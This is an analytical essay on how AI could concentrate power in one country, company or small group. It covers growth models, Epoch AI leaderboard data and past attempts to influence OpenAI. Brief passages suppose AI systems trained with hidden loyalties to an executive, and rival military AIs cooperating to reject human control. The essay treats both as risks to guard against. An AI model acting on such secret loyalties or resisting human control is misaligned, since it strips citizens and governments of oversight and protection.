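Y0 is an economy's starting output, t is time, and k is a constant that determines how strongly size affects growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, Y, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. The table below uses k = 0.01 and two economies with starting outputs of 2 and 1.

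| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 98% |

Most of the divergence comes at the end. The ratio takes forty units of time to rise from 2 to 6, then only nine more to reach 51. If the real economy behaved like this, decades of apparent balance would be weak evidence about the outcome. At t = 50 the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, so it can describe reality only until growth reaches some physical limit. The argument works only if that limit is high enough for output to double at least every couple of years. Davidson thinks output may eventually be able to double in weeks.

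Under the same equation, if one of two equal economies starts accelerating earlier, the ratio of its size to the other's is 1 + (lead ÷ time remaining until the equation makes the leader's economy infinite). For a three-month lead, the ratio is 1.25 when a year remains, 4 when a month remains and 14 when a week remains. Under exponential growth, the ratio stays constant. The case for expecting a single winner is therefore considerably stronger if the growth rate keeps rising than if it is high but constant.

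#### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson raises four objections to his own argument. The first is that countries trade, so the unit that grows may be a trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off to outgrow everyone else, the countries that produce the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country can outgrow the rest of the world on its own only if it already produces more than half of world output.

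He finds it plausible that the leader in AI could reach that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. This makes sense if American output, now a quarter of the world's, grows eightfold relative to everyone else's. The ratio would then go from 1:3 to 8:3, which is a share of about 73%. The comparison with Britain is still generous, because a small share is easier to multiply than one that is already a quarter. A coalition would start closer, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

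No country is self-sufficient, either. Making advanced computer chips involves many steps in different parts of the world, and a country that stopped trading would have to reinvent the work of companies such as ASML, the Dutch firm whose machines print the finest chip patterns. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and could recover quickly if its economy doubled every few weeks. It might also decouple gradually, or threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate favourable terms.

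The model's weak point is its assumption that everyone loses the same share of output. Suppose the leader produces 60% of world output and stops trading with the rest. If its output falls to a third while the others, who can still trade with one another, lose only a third of theirs, the leader is left with 20% of the original world output and the others with about 27%. The leader's share has dropped to 43%, and under the model it now falls behind. Whether a country can cut off trade without falling behind depends on which links in the supply chain it controls, and that can't be inferred from its total output.

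#### Diffusion and precedent

Davidson takes diffusion most seriously, meaning the spread of a leader's technology to others through sale, copying, imitation, staff moves or theft. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades in the twentieth century by adopting technology developed elsewhere. In AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Davidson thinks OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce merely by announcing it with a graph that showed performance rising with the computing power used per question. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own models on its answers, and buyers of phones, chips and robots can take them apart to learn how they work.

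He also expects the leader to have strong reasons to share. AGI would give American companies abundant mental labour, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are in other countries. For example, American systems might direct workers in a German factory to build a new kind of robot. Those robots would be in Germany, and the next generation they built might be too. If several American AI companies competed for the contract, the German firm might keep most of the profit. A ban on such sales would cost the AI companies a lot of revenue and could send their customers to Chinese suppliers.

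So a country that wanted to outgrow the world would have to stop its own companies from making profitable deals, and accept being poorer for a while. Davidson doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do this, and thinks many Americans would dislike shutting out other democracies. He sees two ways it could happen anyway. A small group that seized power in a coup might pursue dominance and use obedient AI to enforce a ban on these deals. Or the United States and its allies might extend their existing export controls on AI chips to leave authoritarian countries behind, in which case laws would be a route to concentrated power.

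The last objection is that people might refuse to form a bloc that excludes others, because doing so would set a precedent for excluding some of them later. Suppose a hundred people control equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could trade only with one another and leave the other forty-nine behind, but then twenty-six of the fifty-one could do the same to the remaining twenty-five. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold the winners together, and that if the winner is a single country, its government can prevent a faction from breaking away. Members of a bloc might also take the risk, as coup plotters do.

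He concludes that a country or bloc could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it had more than half of world output and made a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He doesn't know whether anyone would make that effort or succeed at it. The most likely version is a bloc of allied states, which also gives the least support to the single-system strategy, since a bloc would contain even more governments and AI companies than a single dominant state.

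#### Space and permanence

A lead can also become permanent if the leader uses it to claim something others can't later take back. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have overwhelming resources. Suppose the United States reached 90% of world output through a temporary technological lead. If competition stayed on Earth, other countries would catch up once technology approached its limits. But if the United States had by then taken 90% of the solar system's energy, they would remain behind even with equal technology.

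It isn't clear that a country with 60% of output could take more than 60% of space, since others would have strong reasons to resist. In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought, Davidson and the former Forethought researcher Avi Parrack discuss why the American company SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. That would be a much larger lead than the country has in the economy as a whole. They also discuss how rivals could respond, including by jamming, hacking, using ground-based lasers and attacking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to dominate space but hold back from using it.

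### One company against the world

A company is much smaller than a country. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* (Rose Hadshar, last updated December 2025) notes that Walmart, the company with the highest revenue, takes in about $680 billion a year, equal to around 0.6% of world output. Forethought's essay nevertheless ends by describing how one AI company could outgrow everyone else, which Davidson calls unlikely but surprisingly plausible.

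The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, meaning AI at or near the highest capability of the day. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else, using its superior models to attract investment, and buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then have nearly all of the world's high-quality mental labour, but very few of the machines and buildings needed to use it. The world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. Even if the company spent a trillion dollars a year, it could not buy more than half of it. It would instead have to build machines that build more machines, and do so before a competitor ended its monopoly.

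Suppose the company starts with $1 trillion in physical capital and has nine months. If its machines double in number every month, it finishes with $512 trillion, more than everyone else put together. If they double once a year, which was Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, it finishes with about $1.7 trillion and needs more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion. The result depends almost entirely on a doubling time that nobody has observed. Davidson later revised the essay to treat the company's success as more plausible, reasoning that the relevant AI would be the far more capable kind that exists just after a software intelligence explosion.

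A company can keep its best technology from spreading more easily than a country can, because it can decide not to sell it without asking anyone else to give up profitable trade. But its factories, employees and data centres are all inside some state's territory. A government that saw one firm acquiring more industrial capacity than the rest of the world would have strong security reasons to intervene, and the company would have to hold it off for months or years by lobbying, litigating or making itself indispensable.

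### Whether AI research by AI compounds

Nearly all of these routes depend on AI getting better at improving AI. Even if AI does a lot of research, this produces an explosion only if each improvement speeds up further progress more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down.

Suppose AI does the research, and each doubling of its capability doubles the speed of research but requires one and a half times as much work as the last. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the second takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months, the third takes less than seven, and the infinite series would finish within four years, which is an explosion. If each doubling instead requires three times as much work as the last, the second takes eighteen months and the third twenty-seven, so there is no explosion even though AI is doing the research.

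Computer chips could make the difference between them. Researchers test ideas by training models, and extra AI researchers may have to wait for the same machines. If doubling the research workforce makes research only 1.4 times as fast, the second doubling in the first example takes nearly thirteen months instead of nine, and progress gradually slows. If AI makes four-fifths of the work instantaneous and leaves the other fifth unchanged, the whole process becomes five times faster, but no faster than that until somebody speeds up the last fifth. The blog post *My AI Opinions* calls this one of the largest gaps in its forecast. Nobody knows how progress behaves when there is far more research talent than computing power. Self-improvement could fizzle out for lack of chips or "go vertical".

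By 2026 prominent people in the industry were saying that the feedback had begun. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its own successors. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes the passage and recommends ignoring what AI companies say about risk, since they have called for caution before and gone on releasing more capable models. That recommendation goes too far, because the company's managers can see how much its researchers achieve with and without AI, which outsiders can't, and a record of inconsistent behaviour does not make the observation false. But Amodei gives his conclusion without the data behind it, and his company benefits if customers and investors believe its AI is improving quickly.

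In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research in the way he thinks it has already automated mathematics. He has moved in and out of the industry and led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and he now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. He is well informed, but most of the acceleration he describes is a forecast.

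Faster progress on tests would not settle the matter, because it has other possible causes. Companies have been spending more money, hiring more people and buying more chips. If progress is steady while all of these grow exponentially, each unit of effort is achieving less than before. New methods can also speed up progress. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (James Tillman, Forethought, November 2026) attributes a recent acceleration in general AI capabilities largely to models that use more computing power on each question. To isolate the feedback, a researcher would have to compare how much progress teams with the same chips make with and without AI assistance, and then check whether newer models increase the difference.

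Tillman's main subject could also affect the feedback. Early reasoning models seem to have stopped improving once they used more computing power on a task than they had used on tasks in training. He thinks developers have learned within about the past year, perhaps only in some fields, to build models that keep improving far beyond that point. The Go program AlphaGo Zero is an older and simpler example. It simulated 1,600 continuations per move during training but played better still when allowed many more. If language models behave the same way, a company could use a huge amount of computing power on one important problem, such as finding a more efficient way to train AI, without first training a model on many problems of that size.

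This could widen a lead, since a company with more chips than its rivals could get better research results. It could also narrow one, since a follower with a slightly worse model and plenty of money might match the leader on the few most important tasks by spending ten or a hundred times as much on them. Tillman expects a change in how developers race, but his evidence doesn't show which effect would be larger.

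Most AI researchers were cautious about an explosion before these claims appeared. 80,000 Hours cites a survey of people who had published in leading AI venues, in which the median respondent gave a 20% chance to explosive progress within two years of human-level machine intelligence. Even a real explosion in the laboratory might take time to affect the outside world. *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance that the delay between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them is under three years, and a 50% chance that it is under ten. A leader who needed the wider economy to take power could lose the lead during such a delay, but one who relied on cyberattacks would not have to wait.

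Automation could concentrate power even if its gains don't compound. AI researchers, engineers and lawyers are expensive, so companies have a reason to replace them with software, but a company that does so loses people who could object, refuse or talk to journalists. Dozens of employees may currently see enough of a major model's development to notice if an executive tried to give the model a hidden loyalty, whereas in a company with five employees, perhaps nobody would notice. This could happen at a company that isn't ahead of its competitors, so a close race between companies doesn't protect against it.

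### Estimates of who would end up in control

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. The November 2026 post also appeared in Forethought's newsletter.

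The author broke the danger into separate routes and estimated each, combining direct gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. This makes the reasoning easier to criticise, but a model can't be more reliable than the guesses that go into it. The author gives wide ranges, and the total is best read as one informed person's judgement.

More than half of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Davidson reached a similar view of companies through different reasoning, and Christiano had suggested years earlier that states would seize a dominant firm's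 assets. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all three arguments are based on how strong governments are today.

These figures don't translate directly into C. They assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved, so they leave out any future in which an AI system takes power for itself. Someone who gives superintelligence this century an 80% chance, and solved alignment a 50% chance if it comes, would put the chance of a takeover by a few people with obedient AI at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23, or about 9%. They would then have to add the chance of a takeover by AI that nobody controls.

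They still help show how much the choice of strategy depends on who the winner is. With the example numbers from the first formula, a C of 0.23 gives a break-even q of about 0.38. A C of 0.08 gives 1.2, so even someone sure of picking the winner would do better with institutional work. Most of the difference between 8% and 23% comes from futures where a president or dictator takes power, and a person who joined an AI company would have less influence over those. The assumption of solved alignment reduces that influence further, because if the winning AI does whatever its owner wants, an engineer who made it more obedient has mostly helped the owner.

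Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, worries more about companies. She notes that the leading American AI companies have been within a few months of each other for the past couple of years, but argues that the same gap in time becomes a much larger gap in capability once AI greatly accelerates AI research. This is the reasoning behind the doubling-time condition above. She also argues that societies will need AI to protect them against hacking, fraud, propaganda and drones that use AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. If one company's AI became vastly better than every other system, only that AI could defend against it. A government that relied on it for its army and police would depend on the company's honesty.

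Cotra therefore questions whether governments could stop a company just because they are stronger now. A state might not notice how strong the company had become, particularly if the company kept its best models to itself, or it might already depend on the company's models. But one commenter, nonplus, thought it much more likely that the US government would partly or fully nationalise AI companies and decide what goals their models have. Neither has evidence about whether a company with secret superhuman models would act before a government with the power to arrest its managers.

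Humans could lose power to AI even if no single system, company or country pulled ahead. Cotra points out that the AI systems in rival armies will probably have had similar training. If that training left them all unwilling to accept human control, American and Chinese military systems might cooperate against both governments, even if their goals were different.

80,000 Hours considers extreme concentration likely enough to rank among the world's most pressing problems, but it also lists reasons power might remain distributed. AI might reach a ceiling in abilities such as persuasion or AI research. The feedback loop from automated research might be weak, in which case no developer could keep a large lead. People who distrust AI might deploy less of it, and someone planning a coup might hesitate to depend on a system that could turn on them. If spending shifted from expensive training to individual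 tasks, more companies could reach the frontier, although this would help less if the tasks became extremely expensive, as Tillman thinks they might.

The profile's most important reason is that nearly everyone with power today, including voters, journalists and most of the rich, would lose if a few people took control, so they have a common interest in preventing it. But they may not be able to act on that interest. They would have to understand what was happening while AI changed quickly, and some of their information might come from systems controlled by the people they needed to stop. Dean, in *These Parchment Barriers*, the opening post of a blog from OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, adds that states have always depended on taxes from workers who had to be willing to pay. If data centres produced most of the revenue and machines did the policing, withholding their labour would no longer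 give citizens much bargaining power.

Cotra considers keeping several companies level with one another, but notes that a tighter race leaves them less time for safety work and that nobody could keep them level precisely. She prefers two other measures, both checked by an outside body. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, which would give outsiders the same tools for research and defence. They would also have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them to do otherwise. Like the single-system strategy, the second measure shapes the goals of a model that may come to dominate, but it applies to every developer. It protects people much better from a company's leader than from a head of government who can change the law.

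## Measurements of who leads and whether the leader could have been predicted

Researchers can measure how far apart AI developers are in capability, at least for released models. The research organisation Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models) into a single score.

No single benchmark works for long, because models outgrow it. When every leading model gets 98% on a maths exam, the exam can't show which is best. Epoch therefore assumes that each model has one underlying level of capability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The slope determines how sharply scores rise once models reach that difficulty. A model's expected score is then

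1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 150 should score 50%, one at 155 should score 73%, and one at 170 should score 98%. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the available results at once. It can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results connect the tests.

Epoch AI chose the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of seven points represents about six months of progress.

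### Leaders by model and by company

OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 leading models that Epoch AI counts up to June 2026. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks, and none lasted a hundred days. Epoch counts every new top model, including those from the company already ahead. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times", but some of these changes were between models from the same company. GPT-5, for example, lost first place after 61 days to OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro.

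The lead changes less often when counted by company instead of by model. If releases on the same day count as one, Epoch's scores and dates yield eight changes of leading company.

| Company in front | From | Days in front |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 194 |
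| Google | 25 March 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180, up to 9 June 2026 |

OpenAI led on about 80% of the days after GPT-4 lost its lead, so the leading company was a fairly stable target for anyone who wanted to influence it. A leading model kept its position for about seven weeks, which left less time to influence it while it led.

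Many of these leads are too small to trust. In June 2026, ProPakistani (2026) reported Epoch's announcement that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had passed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead again, by 161.3 to 161.0, in the data Epoch published with its count of leaders a few weeks later. Epoch recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models or tests, so old scores change. GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 159.4 in Epoch's data from late May, so its score rose 1.9 points without a new version from OpenAI. That is about as much as the frontier moves in seven weeks, the length of a typical lead.

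The recalculation also removed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from the record of leaders. In the May data, it had led for two weeks in February and March 2026. Such revisions alter the exact number of changes of leader, but OpenAI's share of the total remains large.

### Gaps in months

Rank alone doesn't show whether a rival is a week behind or a year behind. The next table takes each company's best score in Epoch's data up to mid-June 2026 and converts the gap into time at 14 points a year.

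| Company | Best model | Score | Approximate months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | under 1 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 154.3 | 6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 7 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 10 |

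Two companies were practically level, and seven others were five to ten months behind them. The last four are Chinese. These gaps partly reflect when companies release models, because a company about to release a new one looks further behind than it is.

The open-weight models among them also indicate how quickly capability spreads. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model without the developer's permission, so once one reaches a given level of capability, every company and government with enough hardware can use it. Epoch AI estimates that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, slightly more than its estimate of three months for 2023 to 2025.

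Epoch's estimate that open models lag closed ones by four months is probably too low. Epoch treats an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one scores significantly better, so uncertainty about the scores makes the lag look smaller. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Developers of open-weight models also seem to train harder for public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private testers may use hosting services that run open models badly, which would exaggerate the difference.

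The delay is similar on narrower tests. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The delay was about seven months on a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of the tasks that AI could complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If that still holds, an 8-point gap means the best closed models can handle tasks about three times as long as the best open ones, since 2^(8/5) is 3.03. This is a considerable commercial advantage. Whether it is much more than that depends on how soon the next doubling comes, as in the earlier formula for leads and doubling times.

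### The race in November 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on the index of model intelligence published by the company Artificial Analysis (2026). Astra cost about 40% as much per task as Claude Fable 5.1.

In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's Fable 5.2 appeared on the 9th, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that they scored 65, 60 and 62 respectively on a new version of the Artificial Analysis index. The older Astra scored about 57 on it. OpenAI was therefore behind both rivals for a week, trailing Anthropic by about eight points, until GPT-6.2 Astra put it ahead of Google and three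 points behind Anthropic.

OpenAI's new model scored about five points higher than the one it released two and a half months earlier, in September. At that pace, Anthropic's three-point lead over OpenAI amounts to roughly six weeks of progress, though the estimate is crude because it relies on one company over a short period. Google was about five months behind on Epoch's index in June, but by November it was two points behind OpenAI and five behind Anthropic. The two indexes use different tests, which may explain part of the change. Even so, a five-month gap evidently doesn't rule a company out of contention.

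The leader also depends on the task. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, at about 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's score covers all 122 tasks but Anthropic's covers only 113, because the leaderboard dropped nine that involved a substitute model. Anthropic's own results put Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of Fable 5.2 on a test of office automation, by 53.9% to 51.4%. An actor trying to gain power would need to run a great many models that are good at particular tasks, such as hacking or designing chips, so a cheap model that is slightly worse could be more useful than the top scorer.

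### Computing power and prices

Computing power is more unequal than capability. Epoch estimates that the American company xAI used about 500 trillion trillion arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. China's DeepSeek used about 4.2 trillion trillion for DeepSeek-V3.2, released that December. xAI thus used roughly 120 times as much computing power, yet the two models' scores differ by only half a point. DeepSeek did have five more months to learn from what others had done.

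The computing power used to train a model is also a poor guide to its developer's rank. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, scored three points higher and, by Epoch's estimates, took about an eighth of the computing power to train. Grok 4 never led the index. Epoch labels both estimates speculative. They cover only the training of the final model, not the earlier experiments or the machines that serve customers, where a large stock of chips may help most.

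Computing power is also unevenly distributed among countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in a sample of 500 AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Companies' share of the total grew from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The sample covers only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers and is now old for this industry. Even fewer firms dominate the supply of chips. The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. Neither is a leading developer of AI models, so different companies have power over the chips and the models.

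If AI systems take over AI research, this inequality could matter far more, because money spent on chips would also pay for research labor.

The market still looks competitive. Anthropic charged $8 per million tokens (word fragments) that customers send to Fable 5.2 and $40 per million that it produces, a fifth less than for its predecessor. Eight days after that release, OpenAI cut the price of Astra to match. Google offered Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 and $10 until the end of November, and at double that afterwards. A company would have less reason to cut prices if its customers had no alternative. Falling costs could also explain the cuts, as could a willingness to lose money now to win customers whose payments will buy the next round of chips.

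### Forecasts of who would lead

Few public forecasts name a particular company years in advance. There are prediction markets on the best AI model, but those on the betting site Polymarket have typically run for about a month, which is too short to help someone choose a career. They have also typically used a single public ranking to decide the winner.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and then left its board, made one of the few numerical long-range forecasts. In December 2018 he wrote to OpenAI's leaders that the company had a 0% chance of being relevant next to Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. Just over four years later OpenAI had the best model in the world. The forecast didn't fail, because OpenAI's resources did change dramatically when Microsoft invested a billion dollars in 2019. But anyone who had used it to decide where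 to work would have chosen the wrong company. Because Musk knew the organisation from the inside, his example is more discouraging about predicting the leader than an outsider's bad guess would be.

Other forecasters predicted how far ahead the leader would be, but not which company it would be. Bostrom's comparison with nuclear programmes suggested gaps of years, but so far the top companies have been weeks or months apart. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo and four co-authors invented a leading company called OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and imagined its rivals three to nine months behind. By June 2026 this was about right for Google, Meta and xAI, but two companies shared the lead.

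Epoch's data can also be used to test simpler methods of prediction. Predicting on the first day of each quarter from April 2023 to April 2025 that the current leader would lead a year later would have been right four times out of nine. Always predicting OpenAI, the leader in April 2023, would have been right six times. Choosing at random among the three companies that have led would be right three times on average.

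Nine overlapping bets on one industry are weak evidence, and most of the successes come from a single long run by OpenAI. Still, the comparison suggests that switching to whoever is ahead this month is a bad rule, because Anthropic's and Google's leads were mostly short and people who followed them would have switched too late. It also shows that the leader can be predicted a year ahead to some extent, despite the claim that nobody can know the winner.

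The claim is much stronger over a decade. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, so a reader who tried that year to influence the future leader could not have chosen two of the three companies that have led since 2023.

### Pioneers in other industries

Business history offers a longer record than AI does. In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), the marketing researchers Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis traced 500 brands in 50 product categories. Earlier studies had found that the first company in a market usually kept a large advantage, but they relied heavily on surveys of surviving firms. Those surveys left out pioneers that had gone bankrupt, and successful firms could mistakenly report that they had been first. Golder and Tellis instead used reports written at the time.

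They found that 47% of pioneers had failed and that only 11% of current market leaders had been pioneers. Pampers, for example, entered the disposable nappy market decades after a brand called Chux. Companies that led once a market had begun to grow were much more successful in the long run, and they had entered it an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

It isn't obvious which AI company counts as the pioneer. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI created the mass market with ChatGPT in 2022. The study implies poor odds for OpenAI if it is the pioneer, but much better odds if it is an early leader in a market that Google or someone else pioneered. The base rate therefore can't provide a value for q, the chance of having picked the winner.

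There are also reasons to think that AI will differ. A better AI model may help its owner build the next one, whereas a nappy maker's lead doesn't help it invent the next nappy. The market leaders in the study also usually had competitors, so most of them were far from holding decisive power. But the study does undermine the inference that the first company in a market will end up leading it, particularly when the evidence comes from companies that survived.

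### Company, model or method

What a person has to predict depends on how they hope to have influence. Somebody who wants to change a company's culture or leadership only has to identify the company. The United States has led every day since March 2023 (Epoch classes London-based Google DeepMind as American), and OpenAI has led on most days. Broader targets are easier to predict, but a person can influence much less of a country than of a company.

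Someone who wants to shape a model's goals has to know, before training ends, which model will matter. Even at the right company, today's work would reach a decisive system four generations away only through the training data, tests and habits that the company keeps. Nobody has measured how much of a model's character carries over through that many generations.

The training method is even harder to identify, because it may not exist yet. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The frontier has since advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason in this way. A researcher who had spent 2023 on ways to shape models that answer at once now faced a different kind of system. They could have picked from a list of companies, but there was no list of candidate methods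 from which they could have picked this one.

But a new method also spreads to other companies. DeepSeek's R1 model came out in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI's first two reasoning models, and outscored both. Predicting the method is difficult, but anyone who does doesn't also need to predict the company, as with the published safety technique in the earlier calculation.

### Unreleased models and the size of the field

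All of these measurements leave out models that developers have not released to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities without human help, and selected partners used it before the public could. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before the model's release. The timing suggests that Mythos contributed, but not how much. Epoch's data has no score for the early version of Mythos and lists GPT-5.5 Pro as the leader for that period, so whether Anthropic was ahead that spring is unknown.

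Public rankings can miss a lead or a tie when companies keep their best models private. A ranking is only out of date if every company holds back its best model for about two months, but it is wrong if one company holds back a much better model than the others do. The second case matters most to anyone worried about a sudden takeover. A company would have the most incentive to keep a model private once its models were good enough to speed up its own research.

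The record also covers only years when people did most AI research. Leads of weeks or months in that period are good evidence that human researchers copy and catch up quickly, but weak evidence about a period when the leader's own models do the research and capability may double much faster. The data since 2023 are compatible with both a distributed future and a close race that one company suddenly wins.

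Having few serious competitors makes a bet easier in either case. A random choice among hundreds of companies would almost never pick the winner, but a random choice among four equally likely candidates has a 25% chance (q = 0.25). In the earlier example, with a 20% chance of concentration, that is the break-even point if work inside a company also does some good in a distributed world. If the work counts only when the company wins outright, the person needs to be better than chance at predicting a winner that may not emerge for years.

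## What happened when people tried to steer one developer

Picking the company that will lead is of little use to someone who can't change what it does. Capability scores are evidence about q, the chance of having picked the winner, but not about s, the improvement that work on the winner brings. The closest thing to evidence about s comes from people who have tried since 2015 to change the course of a leading AI company by founding, funding, suing or leaving one, or by sitting on its board.

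Past attempts to steer one developer are useful for seeing how such influence works and where it fails, but we can't calculate a success rate from them. Only a handful are well documented, and they aren't independent, because the same few people were repeatedly involved. Nobody can observe what the companies would have done otherwise, either.

### Founding OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

By 2015 Google had bought DeepMind and hired many of the field's best-known researchers. That May, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit. In December 2015 the two men and a group of researchers founded OpenAI.

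OpenAI's founders made it a nonprofit, which has no shareholders to demand a return, and gave it the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Musk contributed $38 million in its first years.

OpenAI's founders wanted to stop one company, Google, from controlling AI. As a counterweight, OpenAI succeeded beyond what they could reasonably have expected. They didn't have to predict which developer would lead, because they built the leader themselves. But the research cost far more than donors were giving, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took investment from Microsoft. ChatGPT then pushed Google, which had kept its own chatbots largely private, to release one within four months. Without OpenAI, Google might have moved more slowly, or another start-up might have played the same role.

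Musk sued to enforce OpenAI's original purpose. Fortune (2026) reports that he wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure and award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. In May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury deliberated for less than two hours and found that he had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge said in court that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

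The verdict left open whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The time limit is discouraging for donors, because they have a few years to sue over a change of course and may still be unsure during that time whether it is a betrayal or a sensible way to pay for computers.

### A board seat with a $30 million grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board to help oversee safety and governance while the organisation was still young.

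The money was a modest part of the bargain for OpenAI, whose backers had announced pledges of a billion dollars. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, concluded that OpenAI must have wanted the endorsement of Open Philanthropy, a foundation known for taking AI risk seriously. By his count, the grant was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. If he was right, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI the backing of its reputation as well as money, and may have found OpenAI harder to criticise afterwards. His argument also weakens the common complaint that the grant helped to create a dangerous company, because an organisation that hardly needed the money would probably have carried on without it.

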